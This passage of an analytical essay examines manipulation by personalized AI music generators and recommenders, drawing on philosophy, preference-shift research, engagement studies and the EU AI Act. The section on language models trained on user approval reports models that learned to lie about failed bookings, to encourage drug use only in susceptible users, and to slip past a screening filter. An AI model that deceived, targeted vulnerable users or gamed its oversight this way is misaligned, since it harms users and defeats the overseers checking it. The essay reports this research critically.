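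Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people also manipulate each other openly. In one of his cases, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, a man competing for a promotion keeps offering drinks to his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and doesn't hide his reason. If manipulation had to be hidden, the generator would stop manipulating Ben once he understood the trick, even if the trick still worked. Klenk also worries that the hidden-influence view encourages governments to educate users instead of restraining companies. Defenders of the view can reply that a person who sees the influence and gives in has still made the decision.

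A different test is whether the influence bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers only influences that produce behavior without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Few real influences are that powerful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips would not count as manipulation. Taken broadly, the test covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, including dressing up for a job interview and Haydn's chord. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes the person's deliberation worse. The jingle does, because it misinforms the gambler about whether to keep playing, but Haydn's chord does not, because the people it startles have no decision to make.

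In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target, which covers tempting someone with drinks as well as lying to them. Robert Noggle's 2025 theory, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation works by causing mistakes, such as a false belief, an unfitting emotion, or acting against one's own better judgment. A listener makes the last kind of mistake when he knows at two in the morning that he should sleep but plays another track. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works by causing mistakes.

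Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates a person when they

- aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this the indifference view and asks what explains the choice of method. The service uses the unresolved ending because it delays Ben's exit, and would use it even if he had every reason to leave. The generator that pleases him is a less clear case. Enjoyment is a reason to listen, and he discovers it by listening, but the training would also favor a song he rated highly for a worse reason.

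| Test | Haydn's chord | Losing jingle | Generator that holds Ben | Generator that pleases Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the player misses the loss | Yes, unless he could easily find out | No, if he knows it uses his ratings |
| Bypassing reason, taken broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiting a weakness | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on Haydn's aims | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

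Some accounts define manipulation by what the manipulator intends, but a generator has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Others would trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. On that view, a music company that trained a generator to increase minutes played, without checking how it did so, could be manipulating its subscribers unintentionally.

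### What a listener consents to

Music almost never works by argument, and people seek it out because it moves them. Someone who buys a ticket to a sad opera has chosen to be made sad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on an audience's emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. Sarah Buss, a philosopher whose work it discusses, argues that a self-governing person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since romance often depends on it.

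This is a good defense of Haydn and of most of what a personalized generator would do. If Ben asks for music that gives him chills, a generator that times a key change to produce them gives him what he asked for, even if he couldn't explain how it works.

But consenting to a feeling does not mean consenting to every use of it. Ben agreed to be moved while he listens, and that agreement did not extend to letting the service influence when he goes to bed, whether he renews his subscription, or what he will enjoy next year. The defense therefore covers effects within the music much better than effects on decisions about the music. A composer can delay a resolution for eight bars as part of the piece, but a service that withholds it so that Ben won't close the app is using the same device to influence a decision he has kept for himself.

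Changes in taste are harder to classify as manipulation because listening changes every listener's taste, whether or not anyone plans it, and people often welcome the change afterward.

### When changing tastes pays

Most methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, what the system does now affects both the situation and how the person will judge later events. Applied to music, the change from one session to the next is:

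next tastes = f(present tastes, item played)

The function f can include chance. A common objective for such a system is the sum of the ratings that the listener gives at the time:

total = Σ rating of the item played in session t, by the tastes held in session t

Suppose a service plans 20 sessions for Ana. If it plays music that suits her current taste, she rates each session 6, for a total of 120. It can instead spend five sessions on music that she rates 5 but that gradually changes her taste, then fill the remaining 15 with music that she now rates 9. The total is then 5 × 5 + 15 × 9 = 160, so a service that maximizes the total will change her taste.

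If the later music rates only 3 by her original taste, the whole plan is worth 5 × 5 + 15 × 3 = 70 by that standard, which is 50 less than if the service had left her taste alone. The total of 160 leaves out this loss because it rates the later sessions by her changed taste.

The same numbers could describe a patient teacher who introduces Ana to jazz or a service that moves her toward whatever is cheapest to generate. She sincerely rates the later music 9 in both cases, so the numbers aren't enough to determine whether she has been wronged. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which an influence can look sinister or welcome depending on the story attached to identical mathematics. We can use the model to identify when a system gains by changing someone, but not to decide whether the change is manipulation.

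### How far ahead the system plans

A system that plans only one session ahead would not change Ana's taste, because serving it yields 6 and changing it yields 5. Changing her taste becomes the better choice once the system plans seven sessions ahead, when it yields a total of 43, compared with 42 for serving it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two possible sets of tastes, where one action permanently moves the person from the original set to the new one. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. This applies to Ana if her new taste is permanent, since 9 is more than 6. In one of their examples, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first such recommendation at −100 and later ones at +100, so any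 system that plans at least three steps ahead gets a higher total rating by converting him.

Short planning is not necessarily safe. Suppose Ana would normally rate each session 6. An attention-grabbing gimmick raises her rating to 7 the first time she hears it, but she then trusts the service less and rates every later session 4. A one-step system uses the gimmick because 7 is higher than 6, and its ratings total 83 over 20 sessions. A system that plans for all 20 sessions avoids the gimmick and totals 120. Clickbait works this way, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

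A longer horizon can therefore discourage tricks that users come to resent, since resentment eventually lowers the score, but it can also encourage changes that users come to accept, because their acceptance raises the score. A company that replaced clicks with a year of subscriber satisfaction would probably get less clickbait, but it would also reward its system for changing what satisfies people.

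### A simulation of shifting tastes

An earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated the effect. Each simulated user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and users usually chose the items closest to their taste. Users also drifted toward tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily, a rule taken from an economic theory of how people might choose their preferences. Users whose tastes lay in some directions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

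The researchers trained one recommender to plan a single step ahead and another to plan for the long run. They scored both by the tastes users held at each moment, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at each moment | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
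| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run planning, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run planning produced the most engagement and moved users' tastes into one small region. What users ended up consuming had slightly negative value when measured by their original tastes. The one-step recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far, so it influenced users even without long-run planning.

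When Carroll and colleagues gave all three scores equal weight in training, the long-run recommender kept users much closer to where they had started. Engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the one-step version's. They describe the drop as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also tested whether a model could infer them from 7,500 records of past choices. The inferred scores ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, unpenalized long-run planning. Judged by users' original tastes, its estimated score was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08. A company that relied on such estimates might see which system shifted tastes more and still underestimate the damage.

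### Whose tastes should count

If a listener's tastes change, a designer has to choose which version of their tastes to use when judging the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to make this choice in their 2024 paper and found a flaw in each.

| Which judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Tastes held at each moment | Rewards moving people to tastes that score higher |
| Final tastes | Ignores every earlier objection |
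| Original tastes | Can lock people in, or make their later selves unhappy |
| Tastes they would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Tastes held at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Present tastes, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
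| Every set of tastes the person could reach, none worse off than without the system | May permit only inaction |

Relying on original tastes would stop Ana from growing out of anything, and it can even reward a system for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

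The last answer in the table depends on what "without the system" means. If Ana's alternative is silence, worth zero, then even the plan that changes her taste is an improvement, because it is worth 70 by her original standards. If the alternative is a service that plays what she already likes, worth 120, the plan fails.

Some philosophers doubt that there are original tastes to protect. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) defends a relational view of the self, on which preferences arise through interaction with other people, culture and technology. On this view, radio stations, friends and earlier recommenders had helped form Ana's tastes before she first opened the app. That weakens the case for treating the tastes she had then as authoritative. It doesn't make all later influences equally acceptable, since she could still accept a friend's recommendations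 and object to a company's experiments on her.

### Language models trained on users' approval

The taste simulation used a simple recommender, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn when they are trained only to get a thumbs-up from users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, a second language model judged which replies those users would approve of, and the researchers retrained the first model on the results. This is a closed loop, although it adjusts one shared model instead of building one for each user.

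The researchers wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds and chose settings where they expected trouble.

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
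- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

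In a further test, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while answering everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. The model was not instructed to look for vulnerable people during training, but treating the two groups differently earned the most approval from both.

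A music generator that learns which listeners like late key changes could also learn, from the same kind of data, which listeners can't stop after midnight, and target them. If 2% of users were affected, average ratings would barely change. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen explains that such tests can miss the problem because the risk comes from combining a model with what it has stored about a person, and evaluators usually examine the model alone.

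Attempts to fix the behavior worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the behavior. The researchers also had another model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. With this screening, the model stopped lying in the booking task but learned to steer users away from booking, which the screening model was less likely to catch.

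Almost all of this happened in conversations of one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried planning over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. Short planning horizons did not protect the simulated users, because the harmful replies earned approval immediately.

### What simulated users cannot show

These simulations show that ordinary training may teach a system to exploit a human weakness if the system can detect the weakness and is rewarded for exploiting it. They don't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers built them in. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that a system planning for the long run would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and that real settings may differ. Williams and colleagues chose the share of susceptible users and wrote the instructions that determined what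 those users would reward.

In Ana's case, the result depends on how quickly her taste changes. If changing it takes five sessions, the service gains 40 points. If it takes 15, both plans score 120, and if it takes longer, the service does better by not trying to change her taste. The gain would be smaller still if her taste drifted back. The listening experiments with an unfamiliar musical scale show that exposure can create new preferences, but nobody has measured how many hours of personalized music it would take to change an adult's established taste, or how much more the listener would then enjoy the music.

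Simulated users also can't notice a pattern, complain to a friend or cancel a subscription unless a programmer gives them that ability, so real listeners may be harder to exploit. Real listeners may also be easier to exploit, because a simulated user has only the weaknesses that somebody thought to include.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real people, partly because it would be unethical to encourage someone's drug use to see what happens. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct, which supports the general mechanism in a milder setting. Language gives a model more ways to influence people than melody does, because the model can use it to lie, flatter and advise. A generator of instrumental music can only vary timing, sound and the choice of what to play next, but one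 that writes lyrics can also use language in these ways.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bans some manipulative AI. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system breaks this rule only if the technique

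- aims to distort a person's behavior materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision,
- leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behavior and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

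The Act draws on several of the philosophers' tests. Subliminal techniques are hidden, an impaired ability to decide resembles damaged deliberation, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns exploiting people's weaknesses. But the Act also requires harm, which most philosophers reject as part of the definition of manipulation. A trick that only keeps Ben listening for ten extra minutes is therefore not prohibited, however devious it is.

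The European Commission explained the ban in guidelines published in February 2025. They do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU decides the final interpretation. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends on factors such as how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission also recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques unintentionally, for example when training on human feedback rewards them. A company therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody had programmed the unresolved endings.

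Two of the Commission's examples resemble a personalized generator. One is a music platform that detects users' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the users are only listening to music. The other is a game that studies each child's behavior and offers personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The Commission treats this as a prohibited exploitation of children's vulnerability.

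A generator built to please adults who know that is its purpose would almost certainly be treated like the music platform. It would be hard to show that enjoyable songs impair anyone's ability to decide, and the available evidence, including the month-long trial of AI companions, does not show significant harm.

The generator that keeps Ben listening is a closer case. Its unresolved endings could count as a manipulative technique, and he would otherwise have gone to bed. One late night is not a significant harm, but months of lost sleep that damaged his health might be, since the Act's preamble recognizes that harm can accumulate over time. A regulator would still have to show that the endings caused the lost sleep, because Ben might have stayed up anyway out of anxiety or enjoyment. A company's own A/B tests would be the best evidence, since they compare similar listeners with and without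 the unresolved endings.

The case against a company would be stronger if its generator had learned to target children, or to play songs that drew people with gambling debts back to a betting app. The financial harm from gambling would be easier to measure, and Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act could apply without proof that the technique was hidden or deceptive. It is less certain that the article would cover people with insomnia, because insomnia would have to qualify as a disability.

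The ban does not cover most changes of taste. If a service spends five sessions moving Ana toward music that is cheaper to generate, and she then enjoys it more than anything she heard before, she may have lost something by her original standards. But she has suffered no injury to her health or finances that a court could recognize as significant harm. Laws on addictive design would not obviously help her either, because she can stop whenever she likes.

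## Objectives that would not exploit the listener

A music company can legally train its generator to maximize almost any objective. A company that wants to benefit its listeners has to work out what benefits them, and its most plentiful evidence is what they play. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this evidence can mislead even a company with good intentions.

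### Two sets of preferences in one listener

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective side, which weighs the whole session. They treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

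A listening session then has two phases. In the first, each track is worth v to the reflective side and takes up time worth W elsewhere. After each track, there is a probability q that the listener still wants more. The second phase begins when she has had enough. Each track now has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side so strongly that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

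tracks played = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the listener wants five tracks and gains 2 from each, for a benefit of 10. With p at zero, she stops there. With p at 0.8, she plays four more tracks that she doesn't want, so she hears nine in total and her benefit falls to 6. At 0.9, she hears 14 tracks for a benefit of 1. Once p passes about 0.91, she can expect a session to leave her worse off, and her reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The company sees her listening rise until she suddenly quits.

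Longer sessions can also be good for the listener. If q rises to 0.9 and p is zero, she hears ten tracks and her benefit is 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to about 0.83, the company logs the same ten tracks, but her benefit is 5.

Sessions can also get longer because each item satisfies the user less, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. A generator could similarly make Ben listen to ten tracks before it plays the song he wanted at the start.

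Moreish music can be good for the listener, since a song that is hard to turn off may also be a better song. If each track in the first example were worth 3 + p, her benefit would peak when p was about 0.55. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

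Optimizing for minutes played is therefore safe for some music and harmful for other music. A generator makes it harder to know which is which, because it can produce music unlike anything in a catalogue. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision", but a generator tuned to one listener might do something close to that with music.

The model describes overuse but leaves out the lasting changes in wanting that incentive-sensitization theory attributes to drugs. It also assumes the extra tracks have no value to the reflective side, although a real listener probably enjoys some of them.

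### Two generators over twenty sessions

The model also assumes that the content stays equally good. Suppose instead that a listener could use either of two generators for 20 sessions in a month, and that her pleasure would fade with one of them. With generator P, she would rate the first session 80 out of 100 and each later session 1.5 points lower than the one before, but her listening time would start at 40 minutes and grow by one minute per session. With generator Q, she would rate every session 70 and listen for 35 minutes each time.

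| What the developer compares | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first session | 80 | 70 | P |
| Average minutes per session | 49.5 | 35 | P |
| Average rating over 14 sessions | 70.25 | 70 | P |
| Average rating over 20 sessions | 65.75 | 70 | Q |

P's ratings drop below Q's in the eighth session, but P's average rating stays above Q's until the fifteenth. A developer who stopped the test after 14 sessions would therefore pick P. By the end of the month, the listener would rate P at 51.5 and use it for 59 minutes at a time.

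The average rating doesn't account for how long the pleasure lasts. If the developer multiplies each rating by the minutes played and adds up the results, P again scores higher than Q, at 64,095 to 49,000. But P also takes 290 more minutes of the listener's month. If a minute spent on something else is worth more than about 52 to her on the same scale, Q is better for her. The company can't learn from its logs how much she values that time, so it has to ask her or let her set her own limits.

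### What each objective would measure

| Objective | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Pleasure in a track or session | Misses later boredom and lost sleep |
| Delayed rating | The listener's judgment days or months later | Arrives late and relies on memory and current tastes |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants more of | She may ask for what flatters her |
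| Her own goals and time limits | Whether her use matches her plans | Plans can be too loose, too strict or out of date |
| Pleasure, with a penalty when wanting outruns liking | Pleasure and the gap that sensitization would open | Stress can also raise wanting |
| Pleasure, with a limit on changing tastes | Pleasure and how far her tastes have moved | Can stop her from discovering new music |

No trial has compared all six. Most of the field evidence comes from social media feeds, which select posts that already exist.

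### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, the users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

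Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets, which provoked them. A music service might likewise find that listening time reflects pleasure for most songs but not for those that use a particular technique, such as the unresolved endings that keep Ben from closing the app.

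Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the study doesn't show how people would have felt after a month of it.

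*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that users followed partly reflected their stated values (correlation 0.30), but posts that the algorithm promoted ran slightly against those values (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

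Likes and reposts matched people's values better than replies did, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, though they have not yet tested this causally. If some kinds of engagement are more deliberate than others, a music company could learn more from the songs a listener saves than from the songs she lets play.

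### Surveys in the ranking formula

Some platforms now train their ranking systems on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns from random one-question surveys about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. The ranking system promotes videos that the model predicts will match and demotes the others. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

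This is good evidence that a company can improve what users say about its feed without losing engagement, but it doesn't show which goal the company would choose if the two conflicted. Meta added the survey model to a formula that still contains other signals, and companies are more likely to launch and describe changes that help their business.

The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another Meta survey, which asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers were better than clicks or other survey questions at predicting whether people returned the next day. When the researchers used these answers in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

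An intention to return is closer to wanting than to liking. Asked how likely they are to return, someone who loves the music and someone who can't stay away from it could both truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that users benefit in the longer run. In the example of the two generators, a test of 14 daily sessions would still have favored P.

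Surveys also produce very little data about any one person. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of views, and that people answer less than 2% of the time, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who listened to 20 tracks a day would answer one survey about every 500 days.

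Kuaishou gets around this by pooling survey answers from many users. Li and colleagues gave the survey data its own parameters in the ranking model so that the far larger volume of data on clicks and watch time would not outweigh it, and they report that satisfaction improved in live tests. Pooling works less well for music, where private taste accounts for most of the stable differences in how people rate singers, so a personalized generator would need each listener to answer far more often.

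### Judgments made later

The dating app Hinge surveys its users later about how their dates went, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. A music service could similarly ask Ben each morning whether he was glad he had listened the night before.

Waiting slows learning, but a company can partly make up for the delay. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender that predicts a two-month outcome from early signs and updates the prediction as more data arrive. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than methods that used only short-term signals or waited the full two months. The outcome it predicted was repeated engagement with a show, so the same target would favor generator P. A company could instead use the method to predict a delayed rating.

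OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and published a principle for judging it by users' delayed ratings. *Sora 2*, by chief executive Sam Altman, states that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would discontinue the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

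The principle covers lost sleep and boredom, which an immediate rating misses, but a majority is a low standard, since the app would pass even if 49% of users felt worse off. People who had quit in frustration might not be asked. Users would also have to guess how the six months would have gone without the app. A trial that gave access to only some people, chosen at random, could measure the difference.

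OpenAI apparently treated the principle as a standard for the whole product and ranked the feed by other means. *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) lists signals such as views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something, but does not mention a six-month judgment. It states that the ranking should favor creativity over passive scrolling.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, about six months after launching Sora, that it would close the product, and shut it down on April 26. A spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power while OpenAI was trying to narrow its priorities. The closure is therefore not evidence that Sora failed its six-month test,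 which OpenAI had barely had time to complete.

### Goals and time limits

A listener can also tell the system what she wants before she starts. Altman's principles for Sora included letting users ask for videos that would relax or energize them, or ask to watch for only a certain amount of time. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set their own daily limits cut their use by 16%.

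A limit or reminder can backfire if the system learns from how people respond to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after it ended.

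Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, so it had little data on how much they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender went on to show those users more of the videos. They describe this partly as an improvement, because the feed now fitted people's tastes better, but some people were watching celebrity videos when they might otherwise have gone to bed.

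Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks may reduce overuse because a break, unlike a video starring a celebrity, has little moreishness. A music company could avoid the problem by enforcing the listener's limit outside the generator. It could also exclude her responses to reminders from the training data and check that late-night listening falls.

### Penalties on wanting and limits on changing tastes

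If compulsion shows up as wanting that grows without liking, a developer could subtract that growth from the score:

score = average liking − λ · average of max(0, rise in wanting − rise in liking)

The penalty is λ times the average gap between the rise in the listener's wanting and the rise in their ratings, with each rise measured from the first session on a 100-point scale. Suppose generator R's ratings stay at 75 while the listener's wanting rises by two points per session. Q's average rating is lower, at 70. But over 20 sessions R's gap averages 19 points, so with λ at 0.5, R scores 65.5 and Q still scores 70. R would score higher than Q if λ were below about 0.26, and no experiment can determine which value of λ is right.

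Nobody has tested this objective. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of AI companions, some people liked the AI less over time but felt sadder about each week's end, which is a reason to measure the gap between wanting and liking. But the objective could also penalize a generator because a listener had a stressful month, or because she rated it near 100 from the start, leaving her liking no room to rise while her wanting still could. For now, the gap is better used to flag cases for people to investigate than to train a generator.

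Replacing ratings with mood would not avoid these choices, because the affective music recommender raised simulated listeners' mood while lowering their predicted ratings.

A limit on changing tastes addresses a different risk, that a service will gain by changing what Ana likes. Carroll and colleagues simulated a limit based on users' original tastes and the tastes they would otherwise have developed, but a music service can't observe either directly. It could instead ask Ana whether she wants to explore jazz, show her how her listening has changed since January, and let her go back to an earlier profile. Her answers would still reflect her present tastes, but she would know that her tastes were changing.

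### A test for developers and auditors

Developers or outside auditors could combine methods from the music, companion and social media studies into one test of a personalized generator. The design here is a proposal that nobody has yet carried out. It would randomly assign adult volunteers to one of three groups for 12 weeks:

1. a generator that keeps adapting to the listener
2. the same generator, with adaptation switched off after the first week
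3. music that the listener chooses from an ordinary catalogue

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of continued adaptation. The third group matters because people also crave and miss ordinary music they love. All participants would decide when to start and stop.

Every two weeks, the researchers would measure liking by asking participants to rate random tracks, and wanting by how much effort or money they would give for the next one. Each Monday, participants would also say how much they planned to listen that week, and the researchers would compare this with how much they actually listened. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to estimate moreishness. Someone who plans to play five tracks a day but plays ten has the same gap as the listener in their model whose benefit fell from 10 to 5.

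In the eighth week, everyone would stop listening to their assigned music. The researchers would record sleep, mood, what people did instead and how many broke the pause. Before restoring access, they would ask each person whether they wanted the music back and how much they wanted to listen. Missing the music would not count against the generator, since people also miss things that are good for them, such as choir practice. It would be worrying if someone decided during the pause to listen less and then returned to their old level anyway.

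The auditor should publish the standard for failure in advance. For example, a generator could fail if, compared with self-chosen music, it increases listeners' wanting more than their liking and also increases unplanned listening. Requiring both would avoid failing a generator just because people enjoy it a great deal.

Results for vulnerable listeners, such as people with insomnia, depression, ADHD or a history of addiction, need separate analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people per group. If 5% of listeners had insomnia, a random sample would need 8,000 people per group to include 400 with insomnia, so recruiting them deliberately would be cheaper. Adolescents would need a separate trial with stricter safeguards.

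The auditor should also measure more than the outcome a developer set out to improve. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce political hostility. Across all five, hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and their wellbeing did not detectably change.

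Keeping people in such a study is hard. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low response to weekly surveys of unpaid participants on a news service built for research. People who left Stray and colleagues' trial did not differ significantly from those who stayed, but compulsive listeners may be less willing to report on themselves. An auditor should pay participants to answer and, with their consent, keep recording their use after they stop answering.

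### Gaming the ratings

A rating may stop being a good check once a company trains on it. A generator trained on the month's final rating could save its best songs for the last few days, or write lyrics that praised the listener's taste. Language models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user approval learned comparable tricks.

An auditor can reduce gaming by keeping the test's answers out of the training data and asking at unpredictable times. The developer then can't optimize directly for the measure that matters most, but it could train on frequent, imperfect ratings and use the withheld measure only to decide whether to release the result, as companies already do with safety tests. However, if it tried hundreds of versions and released the one that scored best on the withheld measure, it would still be training on that measure.

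### Commercial pressure

Over the month, P would produce 990 minutes of listening and Q 700, so a company that sold advertising by the minute would earn about 41% more from P. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes capturing attention to sell advertising as the usual business model of social media. Cunningham adds in *Ranking by Engagement* that feeds ranked by engagement consistently keep more users over the long run than unranked ones. A company that stopped optimizing for engagement could therefore lose users to a rival that continued.

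The pressure is weaker for a company that charges a flat subscription. It earns the same from either generator and pays for the computing behind P's 290 extra minutes, so it should prefer Q as long as the listener renews. But a listener who can't stop might renew more reliably than one who is satisfied, so a subscription alone doesn't guarantee a better objective.

Some people in the industry think better signals would also be good for business. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms. They saw "much unrealized potential" in surveys and similar signals, for both platforms and society, but also significant barriers, such as the quantity and quality of the data. Meta's test with 10 million users fits this view. But a company would need an outside reason, such as regulation, competition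 or a published audit, to make a change that helps listeners but loses it money.

### Paternalism and intense pleasure

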